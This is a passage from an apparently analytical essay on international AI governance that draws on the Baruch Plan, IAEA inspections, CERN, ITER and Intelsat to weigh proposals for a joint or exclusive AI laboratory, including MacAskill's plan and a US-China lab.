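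The speech, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), supports them on ownership. Baruch asked for "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities and said the right form of control over mines would depend on local conditions. But the consultants had also wanted the Authority to begin with raw materials, so the idea of an early survey did not originate with Baruch.

Under both the Acheson committee's plan and Baruch's, the United States would share its knowledge in stages and give up its bombs late in the process. The committee estimated that the first disclosures might shorten a capable country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year. Baruch promised that the United States would stop making bombs once a system of control was working, but gave no date.

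### Why the Soviet Union refused

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order. States would first outlaw atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months. They would also have six months to pass national laws against violations, according to a press report of the time, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. Checks on compliance would come afterwards.

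Each government asked the other to take the first big risk. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, pointed out that the Soviet Union could bargain only with what the United States didn't know about its research and its uranium. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to disclose both early on, and the United States could then have abandoned the plan and kept its bombs and factories. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some.

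A joint AI laboratory would raise the same dispute over which side should act first. If China opened its data centres to inspectors before American companies handed over their models, the United States could learn what China had and then withdraw. If the companies acted first, they would be relying on inspections that had not yet begun.

The loudest argument was over the veto. The United States and its allies had a majority in the United Nations, and the Soviet Union's only protection was its veto in the Security Council. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably worthless in practice, because war was the only real sanction against a great power, whatever the voting rules.

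Access for inspectors was harder to settle. Stalin did not want foreign inspectors in the country, and they might have found the sites that American bombers would need to hit. The fear was reasonable, since several American generals favoured a preventive attack while the Soviet Union had no bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's survival. Some inspections of data centres would create a similar problem, because an attacker could use a list of a country's main AI sites to choose targets.

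### How the talks ended

Soviet archives show a small shift in Moscow's position, although the Department of Energy's historians write that neither side showed any inclination to change. In July, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko told a closed committee that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. But in October a scientific adviser warned Moscow that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose any checking at all. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin then approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

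At the end of December 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote had no effect because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The number of atomic weapons in the world grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

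In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. American support for Baruch's plan was weak too. Many officials wanted the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army, and thought the American lead would last. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, likened Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile.

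### What the failure suggests for AI

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better drafting and clearer policymaking would probably not have saved the plan. It might have had a chance if the two countries had been equal in military power, had quarrelled less over Europe and Asia, or had worried much more about a long arms race. They also find it remarkable that the proposal got so far. The shock of a world war and the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki led practical politicians to consider giving up a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in existence. Some supported the plan sincerely, while others backed it only as long as the United States gave up little.

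The United States and China are much closer in AI than the United States and the Soviet Union were in atomic weapons in 1946, which might make an equal bargain easier to find. But no AI disaster has yet frightened governments as Hiroshima did. Also, a country with enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after an attack gains little from building more, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop bringing a strategic advantage, so a government may never feel that it has enough.

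The choice of founding members also matters. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and that rivals would likewise consider an AI agreement unfair if it locked in one country's lead. MacAskill's project is open to this objection because it could start without China.

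The blogger Signore Galilei, in *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), concludes that a monopoly on a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than targeted enforcement. That is plausible, but the evidence is a single negotiation between two governments that were already becoming enemies. Emery-Xu and colleagues give a broader reason to doubt a monopoly, having found no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Even so, they think it is too early to rule one out for AI.

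### What the IAEA does

President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1953 to spread the peaceful uses of atomic energy, and it began work in 1957, after both superpowers had built hydrogen bombs. It runs a few laboratories and a small reserve of reactor fuel but has never held a monopoly on nuclear development. Governments and companies own the mines, reactors and enrichment plants, and the agency checks that nobody diverts their material to weapons.

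The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made these checks compulsory for most of the world. It recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other members promise not to build nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. The five let inspectors into some civilian plants voluntarily and keep their weapons outside the system. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

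This exemption makes the IAEA a limited precedent for an AI ban. The agency's main job is to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, while a ban on high-risk AI development outside the joint laboratory would have to bind the countries that are already ahead. An AI regime modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty would inspect other countries' programmes but let the United States and China continue theirs.

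Safeguards work much like a financial audit:

1. A government declares its nuclear material and the design of its plants.
2. Each plant keeps records of what it receives, ships and holds.
3. Inspectors measure a sample of the material and compare it with the records. Cameras and seals show whether anyone has moved it between visits.
4. Inspectors may also wipe surfaces with cloths and test the dust, because tiny particles can reveal that a plant has enriched uranium further than its owner declared.
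5. If something does not add up, the agency asks for an explanation. Its board, made up of 35 member states, can report a serious breach to the UN Security Council.

The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. In a large plant, ordinary measurement errors can hide more than that. For example, a 1% error at a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year is 80 kilograms, or about ten bombs' worth. The agency therefore relies on cameras, seals and frequent visits as well as the plant's records. Chips are easier to account for because an inspector can count them exactly.

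### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites during the 1980s and reported no diversion. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly with a method the Manhattan Project had used. The method was well known, but in practice the inspectors had checked only what Iraq declared. In 1997 the agency introduced an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and lets them visit undeclared places at short notice. Countries can choose whether to accept it.

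Inspectors did better in Iraq the second time. In March 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded that month anyway, and later searches confirmed the inspectors' finding.

In North Korea, inspectors detected a problem early. Samples taken in 1992 suggested that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. When the agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. An agreement with the United States froze its plutonium production in 1994 but broke down in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors and left the treaty. It tested a bomb in 2006, fourteen years after inspectors first found the discrepancy.

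Iran's case combines both problems. An opposition group, not inspectors, exposed a secret enrichment site at Natanz in 2002. Years of sanctions and talks led to a 2015 agreement that limited enrichment and allowed close inspection. It was meant to keep Iran's "breakout time", the time needed to make enough material for a bomb, at about a year. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing the next day, and the United States joined in. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could no longer verify where the most enriched uranium was.

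In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, observes that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings, yet Iran was bombed anyway. Inspectors could measure Iran's enrichment, but the American and Israeli governments still disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. Brundage expects similar gaps in AI. An inspector might know where every large data centre is but miss a company's decision to switch off a safety feature that was slowing its research.

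Brundage still supports an inspection agency for AI, and thinks it plausible that the 2015 agreement would have prevented the war if it had survived. But an AI agency would probably have less time to act, because some dangerous changes to an AI system might take hours or minutes, whereas inspectors had years to argue with North Korea.

An exclusive laboratory would need something like the IAEA to enforce the ban on outside work. The agency's record provides little evidence about whether states could build AI together, because governments have never asked it to develop their most important technology.

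### Where the analogy breaks down

Critics often object that AI is software, whereas uranium has to be mined and moved. IAEA accounting detects theft by checking for missing material, so it offers no help against the theft of a model's weights, which a thief can copy while leaving the original in place. It is more useful for finding chips, which an owner can't duplicate.

Another common objection is that private companies lead AI development. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) points out that organisations like the United Nations are often poorly suited to including private firms, and often oppose it. This is a smaller problem for inspection than for a monopoly. Private companies run many nuclear plants, and the IAEA deals with them through the governments that have accepted safeguards. Taking over development would be much harder than in 1946, when the American government already owned the bomb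 factories it offered to transfer. To put frontier AI into a joint laboratory, a government would have to buy out or compel some of the most valuable companies in the world.

Capability is also harder to measure than plutonium. The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics and weapon design. The IAEA has used the same 8-kilogram figure for decades, but a compute threshold could not stay fixed for that long.

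Hatz thinks the comparison can still be useful despite such differences. If a nuclear policy would fail for AI, knowing why helps people design a better one. The 1946 plans also show that governments have seriously considered international ownership.

Supporters of the analogy mostly reply that advanced chips can be controlled the way uranium is, even though CyberScoop calls data and algorithms "essentially impossible to control". Brundage argues that chip supply chains are much easier to monitor than nuclear ones because one company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes most advanced chips and another, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, while there are nine nuclear powers.

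That comparison is between suppliers of chips and owners of bombs. It would be fairer to compare chip factories with uranium mines and enrichment plants, but chips would probably still be easier to control, since a new country can learn to enrich uranium more easily than it can build a rival to TSMC and ASML. The advantage shrinks once the chips are spread across hundreds of smaller data centres, which Brundage expects to be much harder to track.

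## What CERN and ITER show about running a joint laboratory

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and ITER, a fusion reactor under construction in southern France, resemble a joint AI laboratory more than the IAEA does. In each, several governments jointly fund and supervise one very large machine and share the results. Governments have never banned outside research to protect either project.

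### CERN: cash, equal votes and open results

After the Second World War, European physicists were leaving for the United States, and no European country could easily afford accelerators like the American ones. In July 1953, representatives of twelve states met in Paris and approved a convention for a shared laboratory, CERN. The twelve included West Germany, eight years after the war, and communist Yugoslavia, according to the list on Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's website.

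CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), which took effect in September 1954, limits the laboratory to "pure scientific and fundamental" research and requires it to have "no concern with work for military requirements". The laboratory must also publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. These rules support each other, because governments have little reason to fight for control of findings that anyone can read, and little reason to object to publishing non-military findings.

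Each CERN member state pays in proportion to its national income, averaged over three years, but has only one vote on the council. The council settles most questions by simple majority. It needs two-thirds of the votes cast to pass a budget, two-thirds of all members to start a new programme, and unanimity to admit a country. A state that owes more than its dues for the current and previous year combined loses its vote unless the other members excuse it. Staff may not take instructions from any government.

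Members also made concessions that the convention did not require. The law professor Kevin Frazier (2024) describes in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* how several members closed their national physics laboratories and sent the money and people to CERN. They also accepted that CERN might not spend their contributions in their own countries.

CERN had its first large accelerator running by the end of 1959. Its physicists discovered the W and Z particles in 1983 and the Higgs boson in 2012, and Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web there in 1989. About 12,000 researchers from more than 70 countries work with CERN.

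### ITER: contributions in equipment

ITER began with a proposal between rival powers, when Mikhail Gorbachev suggested a joint fusion project to Ronald Reagan at their 1985 Geneva summit. Fusion joins light atoms, as the Sun does, and could one day supply electricity without carbon emissions. ITER is meant to show that a fusion power plant is feasible by producing 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, though it will not generate electricity itself.

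China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the ITER treaty in November 2006. According to ITER's *FAQs*, Europe pays about 45.5% of the construction cost and the other six pay about 9.1% each. The members provide about 90% of this as components and buildings instead of money. They divided the machine into about 140 packages and invented a currency, the ITER Unit of Account, to credit each member for what it delivers. They chose this complicated arrangement because each wanted its own industry to learn how to build a fusion reactor.

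The ITER treaty, reproduced in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), requires unanimity on the total budget, the division of costs, the choice of director-general and the admission of new members. On most other matters, members seek consensus and, if they fail, vote with weights that reflect their contributions, much as members of the satellite consortium Intelsat did. No member could give notice to leave in the first ten years, and a member that leaves still owes its share of construction costs. Europe, as the host, can't withdraw at all.

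Whoever makes an invention while working on ITER owns it, but must license it free of charge to the other members for publicly funded fusion research. For commercial fusion, the owner must offer the other members terms as good as anyone else gets. The rules are weaker for trade secrets that a company had before it joined the work. If ITER needs them, the project gets a free licence, but the other members are promised only "best efforts" to sell them a licence or the finished part. A joint AI laboratory would have more trouble with this exception than ITER has had, because existing trade secrets, such as training methods, would be among the most valuable things AI companies brought to it.

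### ITER's schedule and cost

ITER's first plan was to finish construction in 2016 and begin experiments in 2020, at a cost of about $10 billion, adjusted for inflation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025). ITER's managers have since replaced the schedule twice. The dates below come from ITER (2024) and the costs from the Congressional Research Service.

| | 2016 plan | 2024 plan |
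|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2025, a brief low-energy test | 2034, with a more complete machine |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 |
| Fusion with deuterium and tritium, the intended fuel of power plants | 2035 | 2039 |
| Estimated total cost | $15.2 billion | $20.4 billion |

The nine-year delay in the first row makes the setback look worse than it was, because the test planned for 2025 would have had little scientific value. The later milestones slipped by three or four years.

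Nobody can state ITER's total cost with much confidence, because each member buys its components at home, at its own prices. Pietro Barabaschi, ITER's director-general, declined to give an overall figure when he announced the 2024 delay, according to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*. An earlier draft document for the American Congress estimated the cost up to first operation at €18 billion to €22 billion. According to Physics Today's *ITER costs are pinned down, with caveats*, the same document also included an estimate of $49.5 billion, extrapolated from American costs, which ITER called "highly inaccurate".

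Feore (2026), in *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market*, reports that in October 2025 the EU's auditors estimated Europe's contribution alone at €25.8 billion. If that were 45.5% of the total, the total would be about €57 billion. This is probably too high, because the European figure may include more than construction and some members build more cheaply. But a range from $20 billion to three times that is remarkably wide for a project that governments have been paying for since 2007. The members have still not agreed on the full cost. Barabaschi (2025) reports that the ITER Council has approved costs only up to the end of 2028, and that national governments have to confirm even those.

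ITER's construction has gone better lately. In July 2026, engineers installed the sixth of the reactor chamber's nine sections almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026).

### Cost made CERN's machine unique

American laboratories competed with CERN for decades. Physicists at Brookhaven and Stanford found an important new particle in 1974, before anyone at CERN, and Fermilab, also in the United States, found the top quark in 1995.

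Frazier describes how the competition faded. In the early 1980s, Brookhaven's scientists could not persuade Congress to pay for a major upgrade. American physicists then planned the Superconducting Super Collider, initially priced at $5 billion. In 1992 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding it, while CERN was working on a similar machine for nearly one-eighth of the cost. Congress cancelled the American project the next year. No other collider now matches CERN's Large Hadron Collider, because nobody else has been willing to pay for one.

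High costs will not prevent rivals to a joint AI laboratory as they did for CERN. Several companies can pay for even a billion-dollar training run because they expect customers to repay it, whereas a collider has no customers. Training also keeps getting cheaper, while a second Large Hadron Collider would still cost billions. The joint laboratory would therefore have to rely on the legal ban on high-risk development elsewhere to prevent rivals.

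CERN and ITER have much smaller budgets than a leading AI company. CERN spends roughly 1.3 billion Swiss francs a year, or about $1.6 billion. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, told investors in February 2026 to expect capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion that year, mostly on computing equipment and data centres. Some of this serves Google's search engine and cloud customers rather than AI development. At that rate, Alphabet would spend CERN's annual budget in about three days, the $20.4 billion estimate for ITER in about six weeks, and the extrapolated €57 billion in less than five months.

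If a joint AI laboratory needed $100 billion a year and used ITER's cost shares, the host would pay $45.5 billion and each of the other six members $9.1 billion. Even one of the smaller shares would be almost 40 times the $240 million that Congress gave ITER in 2024. The laboratory could cover the cost by selling access to its models, as companies do, but that would give its managers a commercial reason to hurry. It might also need much less money with the ban in force, since it would have no rival to keep up with.

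### Open science and secret weights

CERN has a duty to publish its results. A Norwegian physicist can read the same paper as a German one, so Norway doesn't need to worry that Germany is secretly getting more out of the laboratory. Publication would also expose any favouritism that CERN's council suspected. An AI laboratory would have to give its members this assurance in some other way.

An AI laboratory could not publish its model weights without giving the system away, and under proposals like MAGIC it would also keep most of its research secret. Members would then have to trust the people inside to treat them equally. The laboratory could publish some safety research, but a finding about how to control a model can also reveal how the model works.

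ITER's licences are a more useful precedent because they share results among members without making everything public. However, they depend on the owner of an invention being able to notice misuse and complain. That works well enough for a magnet design that a company uses in a commercial reactor, but it would work badly for model weights that a member's intelligence service had copied and was running in secret.

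Even CERN's convention, which requires members to help scientists and information move freely, lets a state withhold information if it considers that sharing it would harm its security. This clause rarely affects particle physicists, but the United States or China could use the same wording in an AI treaty to withhold almost anything of value.

### Frazier's case against a CERN for AI

The founders of CERN gave up no weapon or industry to create it. They confined it to high-energy particle physics, a field with no obvious military use, and nobody expected that the first country to find a new particle would dominate the others. Frazier thinks this is a large part of why CERN worked. With no commercial or military aims, the members had no revenue to quarrel over and could leave scientists in charge.

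Frazier adds that CERN was founded at an unusual moment. Governments were keen on international institutions after the Second World War, and the founders were neighbours who had similar aims and agreed on what the laboratory was for. AI researchers still disagree about which experiments matter most, and national leaders want their countries to win. American governments have restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and South Korea and France have announced plans to become AI powers. Frazier concludes that states would hold back too much data, computing power and expertise for a CERN for AI to succeed. He prefers a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose experts review existing research and write reports that governments approve.

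Frazier's objections concern a centre for studying AI's risks, which would leave companies free to continue developing AI. Most of these objections apply with greater force to an exclusive laboratory, because it would require far more from states. His worry that companies would outbid a public laboratory for scarce researchers becomes weaker, however, because companies could no longer offer the same work if high-risk development were banned outside the laboratory.

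Supporters of a joint laboratory can reply that CERN and ITER have kept rival states working together for decades. CERN has grown from 12 members to more than 20, and it worked with Soviet physicists during the Cold War. ITER's record is more impressive, because its members include the United States, China and Russia. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reports that Russia still has a role in ITER despite EU sanctions, and that the EU still relies on Russian expertise and technology. CERN, where Russia was never a full member, ended its cooperation agreement with Moscow in November 2024.

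The contrast suggests that dependence holds ITER together at least as much as goodwill does. When one country makes a part that the machine needs, the others can't easily expel that country. An AI laboratory's members might have some of this dependence on each other while the laboratory was still buying chips, since those come from very few suppliers. But once the laboratory had trained a powerful model, a member that had copied the weights could leave with nearly everything it wanted.

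ITER's members have also never had to stop their own fusion work. The treaty lets them use whatever they develop independently, and they do. China formed a national fusion consortium in 2024, and the American government published a fusion roadmap in June 2026. Britain, which had taken part through the EU, decided in 2023 to pursue its own strategy. At least 45 companies are trying to build commercial reactors, and some researchers think they may reach important milestones before ITER. In December 2026 the European Commission announced that by 2034, when ITER is due to start research, it wants rules and financing ready for companies to build Europe's first commercial fusion plants.

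ITER is good evidence that rivals can share the cost of an experiment whose commercial value is decades away. As commercial fusion has come closer, ITER's members have put more effort into national programmes. They have had no reason to quit ITER to do so, because membership does not restrict their freedom to compete. A government joining an exclusive AI laboratory would have to give up that freedom immediately, when the commercial value of AI is already obvious.

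### How much of ITER's slowness would carry over

Twenty-one years passed between the Geneva summit and the ITER treaty, and ITER will not start research until 2034. Leading AI companies release new models every few months. The transformer, introduced in 2017, has existed for about as long as ITER's start has been delayed.

Much of ITER's delay comes from problems that an AI laboratory would not have. Its engineers had to repair defects in huge components that nobody had made before. The pandemic closed factories, and the French nuclear regulator had to license a kind of machine that no regulator had licensed before. An AI laboratory could buy standard chips, or take over existing data centres and research teams.

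An AI laboratory would share ITER's problem with the number of members. ITER grew from four members to seven, and its managers say this raised costs by creating more points where one member's components have to fit another's. CERN had more members but moved faster. It collected money and bought what it needed, and its first large accelerator was running about five years after its convention took effect. Founders of an AI laboratory would do better to copy CERN's approach, but CERN's members were not expecting to found an industry. Governments that saw AI as the basis of their future economies would probably demand a share of the work, as ITER's members did.

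Supporters might answer that they want a slow laboratory, but whether the delay helps depends on how the laboratory uses the time. Three years spent testing a working model would give the world safety research. But if the laboratory spends those years arguing over which country hosts the data centre, its members will have stopped their own projects and received nothing, and better training methods will make the ban harder to enforce every year, so some members would start to wonder whether they should have signed.

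### The European plan, which has no ban

The most detailed plan for a European "CERN for AI" comes from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels. The laboratory would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. Per year, that is about seven times CERN's annual budget, but only about 7% of Alphabet's planned capital spending in 2026. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* proposes setting it up under EU law, with EU countries and close partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada as the first members. Member countries would keep ultimate control, and two independent expert boards would advise on the laboratory's mission and on when to build and release larger systems.

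CFG's proposal is modelled mainly on ARPA, the American defence research agency that created the forerunner of the internet, and borrows less from CERN than its name suggests. Programme directors would have wide freedom to fund outside teams, while in-house staff would handle work that needed tighter security. The laboratory would earn money by licensing technology and renting out computing power, and companies could pay for particular programmes.

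The plan could help safety, because the laboratory would study how to make AI systems reliable and how to understand their inner workings, and companies elsewhere could use what it published. But CFG also wants the laboratory to improve Europe's competitiveness "from day one" and to eventually be able to advance the world's most powerful systems. CFG responds to the worry about American spending by arguing that DeepSeek shows a developer with fewer resources can still catch up.

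That is an argument for entering the race, which American and Chinese companies would be free to continue. If the European laboratory paused to fix a fault in a new model, its directors would have to explain to its government funders why Europe was falling behind again.

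## Who would join, who would decide and who would benefit

The laboratory cannot end the race while a capable state stays outside it. In Gan's model, a single equal rival eliminated about two thirds of the possible reduction in risk. States that feel shut out may also react badly. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield warns that a national AI project might lead other states to race, taking shortcuts on security or safety, or to threaten conflict.

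The United States and China matter far more here than all other countries. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report that the two control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. The most detailed plans for a joint laboratory differ on whether to start with both of them, one of them or neither.

### The satellite consortium that MacAskill copies

MacAskill calls his plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the consortium that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States could have built the network alone but preferred a joint project, mainly to win influence in developing countries during the Cold War. It also wanted to stop AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, from building a private system for rich countries only. Congress created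 a company, COMSAT, in August 1962 to work with foreign partners, and two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states signed an interim agreement.

Members invested money and paid to use the satellites. In return they got a share of the profits and free access to the technical data. Votes were based on estimated telephone traffic, which gave the United States 60.1% at first and never less than 50.5%. For fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States also needed the support of partners with 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If a dispute over a budget, contract or launch lasted 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5%, and the votes of those three countries were enough without Europe.

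Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969. The United States secured its early control by promising to renegotiate the terms. The permanent agreement, in force from 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and took the management away from COMSAT. Domestic and regional satellite systems later competed with Intelsat, and its members privatised it in 2001.

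Unlike CERN, Intelsat used a technology that everyone expected to make money. It is good evidence that allies will accept American control in exchange for access and a limited say, but much weaker evidence about rivals. The Soviet Union stayed out and started a small network in 1971, which did no harm because a second satellite network does not endanger the users of the first.

### Shares and votes in Intelsat for AGI

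Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) names nine founding countries: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, despite its importance in chipmaking, to make it easier for China to join later. Other countries and very large companies could buy shares. The project would hire one or more existing developers, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt.

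The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would share 15%, an average of less than 2% each. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, meaning those that obey the ban on unapproved large training runs and do not attack members. The remaining 23% would be for sale.

Votes are proportional to shares. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States would make them alone. Choosing the developer, deploying a model, releasing its weights, amending the treaty and other major decisions need two thirds. The United States and all the other founders together have 67%, just enough to pass them. Even if China bought the entire 23%, it could not block any decision on which the founders agreed.

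That arithmetic is correct only if every share carries a vote, which may not be true. Companies would get shares without votes. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, so non-members' part of the 10% might also carry no votes. The project would sell the 23% in stages, so much of it might have no owner in the early years.

| Shares that carry votes | American share of the vote | Further shares the US needs for two thirds |
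|---|---|---|
| All of them | 52% | 14.7% |
| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 57.8% | 8% |
| All except the 23% for sale | 67.5% | none |
| Only the founders' shares | 77.6% | none |

In the last two cases, the two-thirds rule would not restrain the United States. As a second safeguard, MacAskill would also require two thirds of the founders to agree to a major decision. That means six of the nine, so any four allies could block the United States however few shares they owned. But this second requirement appears only in his description of the plan. The draft treaty text requires two thirds of the votes and does not mention the founders, so allies negotiating from it would need to add the requirement.

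The speed of development is not on the list of major decisions. A safety policy, which needs two thirds of the votes, could set conditions for training more capable models. Within those conditions, the United States would decide how fast to go. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) presents this division of power as the core of the plan. Giving other countries influence over only a few decisions is meant to make the project acceptable to Washington and keep it from getting stuck in bureaucracy.

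### Who would gain from MacAskill's plan

The United States would share the cost, attract foreign researchers and secure its chip supply while giving up little control. MacAskill lists threats allies could use to get it to agree, such as withholding chipmaking machines, selling them to China or building a rival laboratory. Most of these threats would be extreme today, but he thinks they become more plausible if governments believe superintelligence is close. He also thinks they need not be very convincing, because the United States would be conceding so little.

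Most other countries have no frontier developer to give up, so they would lose almost nothing by promising not to train the largest models. In return they would get a share of the profits, cheap but restricted access to models, trade in AI products, and a commitment that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Their share of the profits would be modest. Half of the 10% would be divided equally among countries and half by population. If the project earned $1 trillion a year and about 190 countries qualified, India would get around $9 billion, or $6 per person, while the American share would come to about $1,500 per person. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites an argument that benefit sharing may also appeal to leading states that want a larger share of the world market.

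China would have much less reason to join. It could buy frontier chips and earn a return on its investment, but it would give up a national effort that is only months behind the American one and become a permanent minority shareholder. Forethought suggests limiting the technical access of non-founding members, which would protect the project's secrets but make membership even less attractive. Broader access would make joining more attractive, but China would then have more reason to leave once it had learned the methods.

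China is also promoting a new organisation that is easier to join. According to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), it is meant for all states and stresses sovereignty and development, whereas Western groups tend to admit countries that share their political values.

If China stayed out, MacAskill's project would probably speed up the race at first, because the project's enormous training runs are meant to put it decisively ahead. He accepts earlier AGI in exchange for being able to slow down later. Chinese officials would see the larger training runs immediately but would have to trust that the project would slow down later.

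MacAskill calls an international project tentatively desirable, but says in a footnote to Forethought's newsletter version that he has grown more hesitant since first writing the proposal. He now thinks it more likely that using AI to do AI research will speed up progress only modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. Both would weaken the case for a monopoly. He does not currently plan to take the work further.

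### A laboratory shared by the United States and China

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) starts with the United States and China, which MacAskill's plan would probably leave on opposite sides. It argues that even the leading country should fear the race, because a country that was falling behind might attack before its rival's advantage became permanent. It also rejects disarmament. Building fewer missiles frees money for hospitals, but giving up advanced AI also means giving up the medicines and wealth it might produce.

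Their alternative relies on models being almost free to copy. If both countries received each new model at the same moment, neither would gain a military advantage from it. Similarly, in RAND's game, if coming second is as good as coming first, a country that accelerates gains nothing and only adds to the danger.

Goldstein and Salib propose merging a leading American AI company with a leading Chinese one, perhaps OpenAI and DeepSeek, and giving the resulting laboratory more talent and computing power than any competitor. Each country would get its own version of every model, adjusted to its politics and values. As long as the laboratory stayed ahead of everyone else, both countries would know that they had the best AI available. A promise to share models would not give them that assurance, because either country could hand over an inferior model and secretly keep a better one.

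This makes cheating harder, but a country could still gain from it. A secret national team could start from the laboratory's newest model and get ahead with just one important improvement. Goldstein and Salib also do not propose banning outside work, so the laboratory would have to stay ahead of Google, Anthropic and every other developer to keep the two governments' trust. A ban on outside work would remove that pressure, and inspections would make a secret team harder to hide.

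They also want the two countries to split the computing power used to run models about equally, since a country with far fewer chips could run far fewer copies of a model. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power and China has 15%, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025). To equalize these shares, the United States would have to transfer two fifths of its capacity to China. Splitting only the laboratory's own chips would be far easier to negotiate, but the United States could then still run many more copies of the same model.

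China would gain most immediately, because the merger would erase the American lead, which Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts at around seven months. If China then left, it would take the American methods with it. The United States would be protected against coming second, and would have more to gain by leaving later if it still had most of the chips. Middle powers would get no votes and no guaranteed benefits. They might be safer, but they could no longer play one supplier off against the other.

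The US and Chinese governments are far from running a company together. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that in September they agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that each still sees the other as the problem.

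### A laboratory without the two leaders

The Oxford blueprint is written for countries that would have little or no say in either of those laboratories. Abecassis and colleagues argue that these countries have to choose between relying on American or Chinese models, which lets the supplier copy their data or cut them off, and avoiding those models, which causes their economies and armed forces to fall behind.

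The United States demonstrated the first danger in June 2026. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the government ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Officials feared that hostile users could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreigners from Americans, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy.

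The cutoff lasted less than three weeks. According to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), the government first let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, while foreign customers had to wait until the government relaxed the controls at the end of the month. Customers in countries allied with the United States lost access too, and they got no priority when it was restored.

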